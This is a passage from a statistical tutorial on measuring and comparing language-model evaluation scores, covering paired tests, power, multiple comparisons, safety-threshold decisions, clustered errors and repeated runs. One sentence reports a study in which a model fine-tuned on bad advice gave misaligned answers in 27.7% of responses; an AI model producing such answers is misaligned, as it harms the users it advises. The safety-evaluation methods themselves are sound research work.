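Howard agrees with Fisher's caution, but for a different reason. Under independent uniform priors, if you learned that the earlier checkpoint finishes 80% of attempts, you would have to put 80% probability on the later one being worse. Two versions of one model surely resemble each other more than that. Howard's prior links the two rates through their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Given one log-odds, the other follows a normal distribution centred on the same value with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who learned that one rate was 50% would then be 95% sure that the other lay between 12% and 88%. Even this fairly weak prior lowers the probability that the later checkpoint is better from 0.90 to about 0.85.

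For these two checkpoints, 0.85 is a more defensible summary than 0.90 or "not significant". That figure concerns only the chance of finishing this one simulated network, which had no active defenders. AISI had other evidence that the later checkpoint was stronger. The later checkpoint finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one never did.

### Running both models on the same items

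When two models answer the same items, an evaluator can compare them item by item. Suppose models A and B each answer 200 questions once, with these results:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| A fails | 26 | 54 | 80 |
| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |

A scores 60% and B scores 67%. The variance of the difference between the scores is

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B),

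where the covariance is positive if the models tend to pass the same items. Someone who knew only the two totals would have to leave out the covariance. The standard error would then be √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.67 × 0.33/200), or 4.8 points, and the 7-point difference would be 1.5 standard errors, with a two-sided p-value of 0.15.

The full table supplies the covariance. If b items are passed only by A and c only by B, out of n, the standard error of the difference is

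√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n.

Here the standard error is √(38 − 0.98)/200, or 3.0 points, so the difference is 2.3 standard errors and the p-value is 0.02. The 162 items on which the models agree don't help decide which model is better, so McNemar's test uses only the 38 disagreements. It computes the probability that a fair coin would split them 26 to 12 or more unevenly. The exact p-value is 0.034 two-sided and 0.017 one-sided. With a uniform prior on B's share of the disagreements, the posterior probability that B is better is 0.988.

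Pairing helps less when the models fail on different questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. Pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3. That is still as much as adding 50% more questions would reduce it, and it requires only keeping the item-level results. In small samples, even a paired standard error can mislead because it relies on the normal approximation that failed in the two-model simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. McNemar's exact test or a Bayesian analysis is safer in that case.

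The two checkpoints' attempts on AISI's network cannot be paired, because one checkpoint's first attempt has no special connection to the other's first attempt.

### The number of items for a five-point gap

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. For two models that answer separate sets of n items, Shi and Yin (2020), in *Reconnecting p-Value and Posterior Probability Under One- and Two-Sided Tests*, give the standard formula:

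n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)².

Here p and q are the true pass rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. If the true rates are 60% and 65%, the bracket is 0.4675, the squared gap is 0.0025, and the formula gives about 1,470 items per model. With 200 items per model, the power is 18%, so an evaluator would miss a real five-point improvement about 82% of the time.

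For models that answer the same items, the bracketed term becomes the share of items on which they disagree, minus the squared gap. If they disagree on 19% of items, as in the table above, 590 shared items are enough, while 200 give a power of 37%. If Mythos Preview's two checkpoints have true completion rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

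These numbers are about the same under a Bayesian rule. Shi and Yin compared the usual one-sided test with a rule that uses Jeffreys priors and declares one option better when its posterior probability of being better exceeds 95%. The two rules had nearly the same error rates and power because both use the same data. Prior information could reduce the required sample, but only to the extent that the evaluator has real evidence before testing.

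### Many models at once

Six models form 15 pairs, and each pair tested at the 5% level adds another chance of a false claim. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, 2,000 times. Testing all six pairs produced at least one false difference in 19.2% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests, reduced this to 4.2%. In the comparison of six real models, 5 of the 15 gaps were significant before correction and 3 after it. One of those three was so close to the limit that it was no longer significant under a different but equally reasonable analysis.

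Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's and gives the same guarantee. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied it to all 36 comparisons between the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After correction, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each of the three would have been significant at the 5% level if tested alone. Chandrahas could not pair the models' answers because only average scores were available, and item-level results might well have separated more of the neighbours. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the expected share of false claims among all the claims made, and it finds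 more differences significant.

A hierarchical model treats the AI models' true pass rates as draws from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from the scores, and pulls each score towards the average. The pull is stronger when noise makes up more of the observed spread. For Mandujano Reyes's six models, the scores have a variance of 3.7 squared percentage points, of which noise accounts for about 0.8. Real differences therefore make up about 78% of the variance, and every gap shrinks by 22%. The gap between the best and worst models falls from 5.3 points to 4.1.

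After this shrinkage, a 95% credible interval for a gap excludes zero if the original gap is more than 2.2 standard errors. A single uncorrected test requires 1.96, and the Bonferroni correction for 15 tests requires 2.9. Adding models raises the Bonferroni threshold even if the models are obviously different, while the amount of shrinkage depends on how much they differ. If all six models were equally good, the estimated real variance would usually be near zero and the gaps would shrink almost to zero.

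The correction suits someone who wants to publish a list of differences without making even one false claim, since its guarantee doesn't depend on how pass rates vary between models. Shrinkage estimates the gaps better if the common distribution is reasonable. It can make estimates worse if one model differs in kind from the rest, because it pulls that model's unusual score towards an average that has little to do with it. Six models are also too few to estimate the common distribution well. Reporting only the best of many configurations is a related error that inflates the winning score.

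### A pass rate against a threshold

Suppose we want to know whether a model's pass rate θ exceeds 50%, and the model passes 15 of 20 independent items. If θ were 50%, the chance of 15 or more passes would be 0.0207, which is the one-sided p-value. With a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(16, 6), which gives θ a 0.0133 probability of being below 50%.

These numbers differ because the p-value includes the full probability of exactly 15 passes. The mid-p-value, a variant that includes only half of that probability, is 0.0133. At a threshold of 50%, the mid-p-value equals the uniform-prior posterior probability for every possible score. *Bayesian inference for categorical data analysis* (Agresti and Hitchcock, 2005) cites a similar approximate result for the Jeffreys prior.

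*Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem* (Casella and Berger, 1987) compares the one-sided p-value with the smallest posterior probability of the null hypothesis that any prior in a given class can produce. For many classes of priors the two are equal, and for others the smallest posterior probability is below the p-value. Some reasonable Bayesian could therefore get the same number as the one-sided p-value, although an evaluator with a strong prior may get a very different one.

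A small test can be uninformative even when the methods agree. AISI measures the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, and only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. If the six are a random sample of such tasks, a model with a true pass rate of 80% would solve all six 26% of the time. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate is above 80% is 0.79. The suite would need at least 14 such tasks for a perfect score to be significantly above 80% in a one-sided 5% test.

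### When the hypothesis is an exact value

Suppose a model answers 10,000 two-option questions and gets 5,100 right. The null hypothesis is that the model is guessing, so θ is exactly 50%. Under this hypothesis the standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so the score is two standard errors above 50% and the two-sided p-value is about 0.046. A frequentist using the 5% level would reject the null hypothesis.

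A Bayesian who thinks the null hypothesis could be exactly true must give the value 50% some prior probability, say one half, and spread the rest over the alternatives. If θ is 50%, the probability of exactly 5,100 correct answers is 0.00108. If θ is uniformly distributed between 0% and 100%, every score from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely, so the probability is 1/10,001. The ratio is 10.8, so the data favour guessing by about 11 to 1.

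This is the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, and it grows with the sample. Scores of 60 in 100, 5,100 in 10,000 and 501,000 in a million are all two standard errors above 50%, but the odds for the null hypothesis are about 1 to 1, 11 to 1 and 108 to 1 respectively. The uniform alternative puts most of its weight on pass rates that the results rule out, such as 30% or 80%. The share of pass rates compatible with the score shrinks as the sample grows, so the odds increase with √n.

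The binomial model is right here and data are plentiful, but the Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not guarantee that the Bayesian and frequentist results agree, because it requires a smooth prior and this one puts half its weight on a single point. If the evaluator uses a uniform prior instead, the 95% credible interval runs from 50.02% to 51.98%, almost the same as the confidence interval.

Bayesians reply that the p-value exaggerates the evidence. The alternative that fits the data best, θ = 51%, makes the result only 7.4 times as probable as guessing does. With equal prior odds, no alternative can bring the probability of guessing below 12%, even though the p-value is under 5%. Casella and Berger cite work by James Berger and Thomas Sellke, who found that the p-value for an exact null hypothesis is much smaller than the lowest Bayesian probability of that hypothesis.

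Frequentists reply that the 11 to 1 comes from an arbitrary alternative. If the alternative is uniform between 45% and 55%, the odds are about even, and if it is uniform between 48% and 52%, they are 2.3 to 1 against guessing. The 5,100 correct answers don't determine which range to use. Shi and Yin also reject putting a lump of prior probability on exactly 50%. They treat a two-sided test as a pair of one-sided tests with a smooth prior, and double the smaller of the two posterior probabilities. For this score that gives 0.046, which matches the p-value, but they acknowledge that the doubled number is not the probability of any single event.

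Which reply is better depends on whether the exact value could be true. A model that knows nothing about the subject would score 50% on two-option questions with shuffled answers, so a lump at 50% makes sense. Two different models almost never have exactly equal pass rates, so it is more useful to ask how large the gap is. Howard leaves out exact equality for a similar reason. An evaluator who tests an exact value should report the odds for several alternatives, chosen before seeing the results.

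### Error rates and the costs of a wrong decision

When there is a safety threshold, the estimated pass rate is used to make a decision. For example, a developer might plan to add costly safeguards if a model's pass rate on a class of dangerous tasks exceeds 50%, and have 20 independent tasks to test it with. The developer then has to choose how many passes out of 20 will trigger the safeguards.

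If the alarm requires evidence of danger at the 5% level, it is raised at 15 or more passes. If it is raised unless there is evidence of safety at the same level, the threshold drops to 6. The choice of null hypothesis determines which error is limited to 5%, false alarms under the first rule or missed dangers under the second.

A cost-based rule starts from the posterior probability that θ is above 50%. It raises the alarm if

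P(above 50%) × cost of a missed alarm > P(at or below 50%) × cost of a false alarm.

If a missed alarm is nine times as bad as a false one, the developer should act once the probability that the pass rate is above the threshold exceeds 10%. With a uniform prior, that probability is 9.5% after 7 passes and 19% after 8, so the cutoff is 8 passes.

| Alarm raised at | False alarms if the true rate is 35% | Missed alarms if the true rate is 65% |
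|---|---|---|
| 15 or more passes | 0.03% | 75% |
| 8 or more passes | 40% | 0.6% |
| 6 or more passes | 75% | 0.03% |

The rule that requires proof of danger misses a model with a 65% pass rate three times in four. Its cutoff is roughly the one you would choose if you thought a false alarm was 19 times as bad as missing a dangerous model, and few people would deliberately choose that ratio for a dangerous capability. A frequentist can also arrive at a cutoff of 8 by choosing error rates with the costs in mind. That means accepting an 87% chance of an alarm when the true rate is exactly 50%, so someone who always tests at the 5% level would never choose it.

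An outsider can check the error rates stated for an error-rate rule without agreeing on a prior or on the costs. This is a practical advantage because a developer who would lose money from an alarm has a reason to understate the cost of missing a dangerous model. Publishing the cost ratio and the prior before testing would reduce the risk of this. A more careful calculation would let the cost of a miss rise with the pass rate, since missing a model that succeeds on 90% of dangerous tasks is presumably worse than missing one that succeeds on 51%. The developer would then average the cost over the posterior, and a wide posterior with some weight on very high pass rates could justify the safeguards even when the most probable rate is below the threshold.

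## When questions are not independent: how a wrong model affects both methods

Writing a new test scenario takes much more work than rewording an old one. A safety team might therefore write 20 scenarios and produce ten variants of each by changing names, phrasing and the order of details. The team then has 200 results, but a model that passes one variant of a scenario will probably pass most of the others. The Wald interval and the Beta posterior both treat the 200 results as independent, so both are much too narrow.

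### Twenty scenarios with ten variants each

Suppose the model passes 120 of the 200 tests, and that the 20 scenarios have these numbers of passes out of ten:

10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0

The estimand is the average pass rate over all scenarios of this kind. An analyst who pools the results gets a 95% Wald interval from 53.2% to 66.8%. With a uniform prior, the pooled posterior is Beta(121, 81), and its 95% credible interval runs from 53.1% to 66.5%.

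Let ρ be the correlation between two variants of the same scenario, which is about 0.5 in these data. The variance of a scenario's total is the sum of ten variances, one for each result, and 90 covariances, one for each ordered pair of results. At a correlation of 0.5 each covariance is half the size of a variance, so the sum is 10 + 45 = 55 times the variance of one result. Ten independent results would give only 10 times that variance. The ratio, 5.5, is the design effect, a term from survey sampling. For m variants per scenario, it is

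design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

The 200 results therefore carry as much information as about 36 independent ones (200/5.5). The true standard error is √5.5 ≈ 2.35 times the pooled one, or 8.1 percentage points instead of 3.5. The pooled 95% interval extends 1.96 pooled standard errors on each side of the estimate, which equals 0.84 true standard errors. A normally distributed estimate falls that close to the true value about 60% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval has about 60% coverage.

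The credible interval has the same coverage because its endpoints are nearly the same. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals fail too, since they also assume a binomial count. The error also affects decisions. The pooled posterior gives a 0.998 probability that the pass rate exceeds 50%, but using the correct standard error gives about 0.89.

Extra variants add little information. With ten times as many variants of the same 20 scenarios, the 2,000 results would have a design effect of 50.5 and be equivalent to about 40 independent results instead of 36. Adding scenarios with the same number of variants each reduces the real uncertainty, but the pooled intervals shrink at the same rate, so their coverage stays at 60%. With 200 scenarios and one variant each, the design effect would be 1 and the pooled analysis would be correct.

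### The size of the effect in real evaluations

The advice to correct for clusters in language-model evaluations comes largely from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which Anthropic's recommendations summarise. Miller compared standard errors with and without the correction on three benchmarks. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.88. This implies a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question. The factor was 3.05 on DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages.

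Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked coverage by drawing small evaluations from a large set of graded answers. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills each template with different names and numbers. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on the problems and compared ways of choosing 100 of them. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the score had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points over repeated draws, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the target 51% of the time. With one problem from each of 100 templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 points and coverage was 99%. The wrong model made intervals too narrow in the first case and too wide in the second, where Qiu drew a large share of a limited set of templates without replacement, which makes scores vary less than the ordinary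 formula assumes.

Variants of a template resemble each other closely, with a correlation of 0.74 in Qiu's data. Coding tasks from the same software repository are much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such tasks from 12 repositories, the typical correlation was below 0.04. Even so, clusters of 20 tasks raised the standard deviation of a 40-task score from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Safety evaluations often ask a model the same question many times. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad advice and found misaligned answers in 27.7% of 2,100 responses to 83 prompts. Nadaf treats the prompt, rather than the response, as the unit of analysis and reports an interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the 2,100 responses were independent, the interval would run from about 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide.

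### Where the posterior goes under a wrong model

Under a misspecified model, the posterior cannot settle on the true distribution of the results. It settles instead on the closest distribution that the model allows, where "closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p₀(y) is the true probability of a set of results y and p(y, θ) is its probability under the model, the divergence is

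D(θ) = Σ p₀(y) × ln[p₀(y) / p(y, θ)],

summed over all possible sets of results. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The value of θ that minimises it is called the pseudo-true value. Maximum likelihood, the frequentist method that picks the θ under which the observed results are most probable, converges to the same value.

In the pooled model, only one part of the divergence depends on θ. If π is the true average pass rate, that part is

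−[π ln θ + (1 − π) ln(1 − θ)]

for each result, and it is smallest at θ = π. Correlation between variants does not enter this expression, so the pooled estimate converges to the right pass rate even though the model is wrong about everything else. Only its stated precision is wrong.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that when the model is wrong, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate. However, its width comes from the assumed model and need not match how much the estimate varies between samples. In their example, an analyst assumes normally distributed data with a variance of 1, but the true variance is σ². The 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on each side of the mean when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ² is 5.5, coverage is 60%, as in the pooled analysis of the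 20 scenarios. If σ² is 0.25, coverage is 99.99%.

The sandwich formula gives the correct variance. It treats each scenario, with its ten results, as one observation. Let H be the average curvature of one scenario's log-likelihood at the pseudo-true value, and J the variance of its slope there. With k scenarios,

- the variance of the posterior is approximately H⁻¹ / k
- the variance of the estimate is approximately H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / k.

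The sandwich formula is named for J's position between two copies of H⁻¹. When the model is right, J equals H and the two variances agree. For ten variants with an average pass rate of 60%, H is 10/0.24 = 41.7, while J is 55/0.24 = 229 because it includes the covariances. With 20 scenarios, the first formula gives a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points and the sandwich formula gives 8.1. The ratio of J to H, 5.5, is the design effect. For a model with several parameters, H and J are matrices and the same formula applies.

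### When the centre is wrong too

The sandwich formula corrects the variance around the pseudo-true value, but that value may not be the quantity the evaluator wants. Halbert White, whose 1982 paper made the formula widely known, warned that the estimator converges to a well-defined limit but "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest". *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2026) makes the same point about economics, where researchers routinely use sandwich standard errors.

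When scenarios have different numbers of variants, the pooled pass rate can differ from the average over scenarios. Suppose half the scenarios have one variant and a pass rate of 80%, while the other half have 19 variants and a pass rate of 40%. The average over scenarios is 60%, but the pooled pass rate is (0.8 + 19 × 0.4)/20 = 42%. A sandwich interval would correctly describe the uncertainty around 42%, but if the estimand is the average over scenarios, adding scenarios would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Averaging within each scenario first, and then across scenarios, fixes this.

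Qiu found a smaller error of this kind on SWE-bench Verified. Choosing repositories with equal probability gives small repositories more weight than they have in the full benchmark, and this lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. Reweighting the tasks to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty removed most of the bias.

With a more complicated model, the centre of the interval can be wrong even if the sampling is perfect. For example, a curve that predicts success from task difficulty may have the wrong shape. Even the best fit of that curve can then give a poor estimate of the pass rate on hard tasks, and correcting the standard error won't fix the estimate.

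### Clustered standard errors and the number of clusters

The clustered standard error applies the sandwich formula to an average. If the result for variant i of scenario c is s(i, c) and the overall average is s̄, Miller's formula is

SE² (clustered) = SE² (pooled) + (1/n²) × Σ [s(i, c) − s̄] × [s(j, c) − s̄],

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different variants i and j within the same scenario. For the 20 scenarios, the pooled part is 48/200² and the sum adds 210/200². The standard error is therefore √258/200, or 8.0 points, and the interval runs from 44.3% to 75.7%.

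This method requires independent scenarios, but it doesn't require any particular distribution of pass rates or the same correlation in every scenario. It needs many scenarios because it estimates the variation between them from the sample. If the scenarios are equal in size and their totals are roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval contains the true pass rate about 93% of the time with 20 scenarios, 90% with ten and 85% with five.

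Simulations agree with this pattern. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found 95% coverage for clustered intervals, but it simulated 10,000 results in clusters of at most 100, so it always had at least 100 clusters. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) used frames from broadcasts and combined a small number of labels with machine predictions. Intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true value in 25% to 54% of simulations. Clustered intervals had 93% to 95% coverage in every setting except one with few labelled broadcasts, where coverage was 88%.

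Miller's paper gives no correction for small numbers of clusters. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a rule of thumb from the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller that calls for about 50 clusters. A simple correction multiplies the variance by k/(k − 1) and replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 scenarios, that value is 2.09 and the interval widens slightly to 42.8% to 77.2%. For four scenarios with 10, 8, 5 and 1 passes out of ten, the uncorrected interval is 27% to 93% and the corrected one is −2% to 122%. The corrected interval covers every possible pass rate, so four scenarios alone provide almost no information about the population.

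Qiu therefore proposes estimating the correlation from other data, such as a pilot or earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. For the evaluations with ten problems from each of ten templates, a pilot on 15 other questions gave a correlation of 0.74 and a multiplier of 2.8, which raised coverage to 93%. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates from the evaluation itself, reached 85% on the same evaluations. On SWE-bench Verified, the bootstrap's coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one, since resampling a single repository always gives the same sample. Using a multiplier estimated from earlier systems' results kept coverage at 94% or above.

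Using a borrowed correlation assumes that the new model behaves like the earlier ones. Qiu found that the correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across systems on SWE-bench Verified, so the correction suits a typical system better than an unusual one. The correction also failed for pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. With ten problems per template, coverage was only 76%, possibly because the pilot was too small to estimate the correlation for pass@16 well.

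### Three ways to repair the posterior

A Bayesian can model the dependence between questions by giving each scenario its own pass rate, as Bowyer and colleagues did for clustered questions. With their model and priors, the 20 scenarios give an interval of about 44% to 73%.

The model makes more assumptions than the clustered standard error does. It assumes that a Beta distribution describes how pass rates differ between scenarios, that variants are independent once the scenario's pass rate is known, and that the number of variants is unrelated to difficulty. But it can predict results on a new scenario, and its intervals never go below 0% or above 100%. With only four scenarios, it gives a usable range instead of −2% to 122%, but much of the extra precision comes from the prior for how much scenarios differ.

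Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, keeps the wrong model but replaces its posterior with a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with the sandwich variance. Müller shows that in large samples, decisions based on this distribution generally have a lower average loss over repeated samples than decisions based on the original posterior. For the 20 scenarios, the distribution has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 8.0 points, so its 95% interval matches the one from the clustered standard error. *A Bayesian ‘sandwich’ for variance estimation* (2022) describes Müller's approach as using an artificial normal likelihood, which an evaluator can combine with a prior in the usual way.

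Müller's method has the same weaknesses as the sandwich formula. It needs enough clusters to estimate J, it keeps the pseudo-true value as its centre, and a normal distribution fits poorly when pass rates are near 0% or 100%. After a perfect score in every scenario, the estimated variance would be zero and the interval would shrink to a single point, as the Wald interval does.

Tempering reduces the influence of the results by raising the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) proves a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for the resulting posteriors that allows for wrong models and dependent data. Tempering multiplies the curvature of the log-likelihood by α, so in large samples it divides the posterior variance by α. With α = 1/5.5, the 120 passes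 and 80 failures count as 21.8 passes and 14.5 failures. A uniform prior then gives Beta(22.8, 15.5) and an interval from 43.8% to 74.3%.

The prior also has more influence after tempering, because the data now count as about 36 results instead of 200. The Beta(3, 7) prior, for example, gives a posterior mean of 58.6% with the pooled likelihood but 53.5% with the tempered one.

Tempering needs a good value for the power, which the design effect supplies here because the model has a single parameter. If an evaluation also included 100 unrelated questions, the correct power would be 1 for those questions and 1/5.5 for the scenarios. Using one power for all the results would overstate or understate the precision of at least one of the two pass rates.

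Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use tempering for a more serious problem. They simulated regression data in which the noise varied between observations, although the model assumed it was constant. As the sample grew, the standard posterior favoured increasingly complicated models instead of settling on a good one. Their method, SafeBayes, sets the power from the data and tends to make it small when the posterior fails to concentrate. It gave encouraging results in their simulations, but it was not designed to produce 95% coverage, so an evaluator cannot assume that it would choose 1/5.5 for the 20 scenarios.

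The next table gives the intervals for the 20 scenarios, in percent.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Pooled Wald | 53.2 to 66.8 |
| Pooled Beta posterior | 53.1 to 66.5 |
| Clustered standard error | 44.3 to 75.7 |
| Clustered standard error with t correction | 42.8 to 77.2 |
| Beta model with scenario effects | about 44 to 73 |
| Normal posterior with sandwich variance | 44.3 to 75.7 |
| Tempered Beta posterior | 43.8 to 74.3 |

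The choice between frequentist and Bayesian methods barely matters when both treat the questions as independent, since both pooled intervals are wrong by the same amount. Once the methods account for the dependence between questions in the same scenario, the choice matters a little with 20 scenarios and a lot with four. For an average over 50 or more scenarios, the clustered standard error is the simplest choice and needs the fewest assumptions. With fewer scenarios, an evaluator has to add outside information, either as a prior on the differences between scenarios or as a correlation from earlier results.

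### Finding the fault with a posterior predictive check

A posterior predictive check tests whether a fitted model could plausibly have produced the observed results. The analyst draws a pass rate from the posterior, simulates a new set of results from the model and calculates a summary statistic. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst compares the simulated statistics with the same statistic for the observed results.

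One useful check of the pooled model is to count the scenarios with nearly unanimous results, meaning at most one pass or at most one failure. At a pass rate of 60%, the probability that ten independent results are this lopsided is 4.8%, so the model predicts about one such scenario in 20. The real data have 12. Even allowing for uncertainty about the pass rate, fewer than one in a million simulations from the pooled model would produce at least 12. The Beta model with scenario effects predicts about 11, given an average pass rate of 60% and a correlation of 0.5.

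The check can detect a fault only if the fault affects the summary being compared. If the analyst had compared total passes instead, the simulated totals would have centred on about 120, the same as the real total, and the pooled model would have appeared to fit well, because a model with one free pass rate can always match the total. It is better to compare a summary the model was not fitted to match, such as the spread of scores between scenarios, repositories or authors.

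A failed check shows that results are grouped, but the analyst still has to decide whether the grouping affects the uncertainty. Qiu sorted the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, and found a correlation of 0.40 between results within groups. When each simulated evaluation used problems from only 12 of the groups, ordinary intervals had 58% coverage, and correcting for the design effect raised coverage to 95%. When every evaluation had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. The pooled model would fail a check for differences between groups in both cases, but the intervals need widening only if repeating the evaluation would draw different groups.

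## Repeated runs and hierarchical models

Ten runs of one question resemble each other, as ten variants of one scenario do, but the evaluator also knows that the runs are independent draws with the same probability of success. The evaluator can therefore calculate how much of a score's uncertainty comes from the choice of items and how much from random variation between runs.

### Why more runs cannot replace more items

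Let p(i) be the probability that a model passes item i. The item variance, V(items), is the variance of p(i) over the population of items. The run variance, V(runs), is the average of p(i) × (1 − p(i)), which is the variance of a single run at a fixed item. If an evaluator draws n items at random and runs each one K times, the overall pass rate has variance

Var = V(items)/n + V(runs)/(n × K).

More items shrink both terms, while more runs shrink only the second. The first term disappears for the bank pass rate because the items are fixed.

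The table of 12 items and six runs in the first section gives estimates of both variances. The run variance is 0.094. The item scores have a variance of 0.187, but part of that is chance variation, because each score comes from only six runs. Subtracting 0.094/6 leaves an item variance of 0.171. The next table uses these values to predict the standard error of the population pass rate under other designs.

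| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 14.9 |
| 12 | 6 | 72 | 12.5 |
| 12 | unlimited | unlimited | 11.9 |
| 24 | 3 | 72 | 9.2 |
| 36 | 2 | 72 | 7.8 |
| 72 | 1 | 72 | 6.1 |

With 72 runs to spend, one run at each of 72 items gives about half the standard error of six runs at each of 12. But items cost money too. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per item is

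K = √[(cost of an item / cost of a run) × V(runs)/V(items)].

If writing and checking an item costs 100 times as much as running it once, this comes to about seven runs per item. If new items are free, one run per item is best.

### How large the two variances are in practice

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both sources of variation for many pairs of language models. Wang found that if a model's overall pass rate is p, its item pass rates roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most items near 0% or 100%. Under this distribution, the item variance and the run variance both equal p(1 − p)/2. Unlimited runs of each item would therefore remove half the variance of a single model's score and reduce its standard error by 29%.

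Wang's example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, shows the same limit. If two models each score about 50% and the analysis ignores that both answered the same problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 6 percentage points with one run per problem. Averaging over many runs reduces it only to 4 points.

A paired analysis of the same problems also gives 4 points with one run, but averaging over many runs reduces that to between 1 and 2. Pairing cancels most of the item variance but not the run-to-run variance. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same saved model, and the standard error from items was about a sixth of the standard error from single runs. Averaging 36 runs would let an evaluator detect a difference about a quarter as large as a single run would.

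Wang's main finding, that run noise usually exceeds item noise, is about these paired differences. It is a good reason to repeat runs when comparing two similar models, but repeating runs won't necessarily give a precise estimate of one model's pass rate. The relative size of the two kinds of noise also depends on temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, run noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise was larger at 0.2, although the total hardly changed. All of Wang's measurements come from tests that score whether answers are correct, and they don't account for clusters of related questions.

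Wang warns against repeating the whole evaluation a few times and using only the spread of the total scores to measure uncertainty, and criticises the intervals published for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for this reason. Such an interval describes only the bank pass rate. The method is also an inefficient way to measure run noise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate from the spread of the five totals had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the results on each question.

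The other warning is that, without the subtraction that reduced 0.187 to 0.171, random variation between runs counts as a difference between items. Wang drew five runs per question from a large set of real results on MATH-500 and estimated the item variance of the difference between two models. The uncorrected estimates were off by about 70% even with 2,000 questions, because adding questions does not remove an error present in every one of them.

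Safety evaluations involve the same choice between more items and more repetitions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning had changed models' behaviour, using 30 questions per trait with six paraphrases of each. Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit, so the 180 prompts for a trait count as 30 clusters. Most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the AI judge that scored its answers, and Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would.

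### A separate prior for every item

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Bayesian method for repeated runs. It gives each item its own pass rate and prior, calculates a posterior for each item and averages the results. For graded answers, such as "wrong", "partly right" and "right", it replaces the Beta prior with a Dirichlet prior, its equivalent for three or more outcomes. The evaluator assigns a value to each outcome and estimates the average value.

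For passes and failures with uniform priors, an item with c passes in K runs has the posterior Beta(c + 1, K − c + 1), whose mean is m = (c + 1)/(K + 2). The estimate for n items is the average of these means, and its posterior variance is

σ² = (1/n²) × Σ m(1 − m)/(K + 3).

The target is the bank pass rate. For the table of 12 items and six runs, the method estimates it at 50% with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, close to the 3.6 from the standard frequentist formula for the bank, but the AI model in that table happened to score exactly 50%.

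Now take 30 items with one run each and 27 passes. Every passed item has the posterior Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 2/3, and every failed item has Beta(1, 2), with a mean of 1/3. The overall estimate is

(27 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3)/30 = 63.3%.

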